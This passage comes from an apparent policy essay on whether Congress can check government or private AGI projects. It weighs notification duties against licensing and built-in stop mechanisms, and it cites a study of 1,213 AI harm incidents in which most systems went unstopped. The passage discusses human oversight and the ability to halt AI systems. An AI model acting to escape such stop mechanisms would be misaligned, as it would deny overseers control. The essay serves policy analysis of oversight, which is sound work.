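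Both bills assume that the president controls the force Congress wants to restrain, but private companies control most AGI research. A law that covered only government projects could even make matters worse by giving a president a reason to leave the work with a friendly company, where no committee would hear about it. The combined design avoids this only by regulating companies directly, which makes it closer to industrial regulation than to a war powers law.

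Technical problems may also matter more than legal ones. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80 percent of them. In cases of economic and informational harm, people mostly lacked the legal authority to stop the system, while for systems that act on their own, they mostly lacked the technical ability. Two language models classified the incidents, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that a vote in Congress would often make no difference. Perez would instead require a working way to stop a system at every site where someone could halt it, give officials emergency power over the infrastructure it runs on, and plan for cases where the stop fails.

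Others doubt Congress itself. O'Keefe calls it reasonable to worry that a gridlocked and polarized legislature would cripple the government's use of AI, but argues that a heavily automated executive without stronger oversight would be worse. That is a good reason to want a check, though it doesn't show that Congress could provide one quickly enough.

These objections are convincing for private research and for emergencies that last minutes. In those cases, a licensing system or a duty to build in a means of stopping would do more than any consultation committee. The objections are weaker for a secret government project like the one in the scenario, because an official has to authorize it and the planning takes months. Without a duty to notify Congress, perhaps nobody outside the executive branch and its contractor would know about the project.
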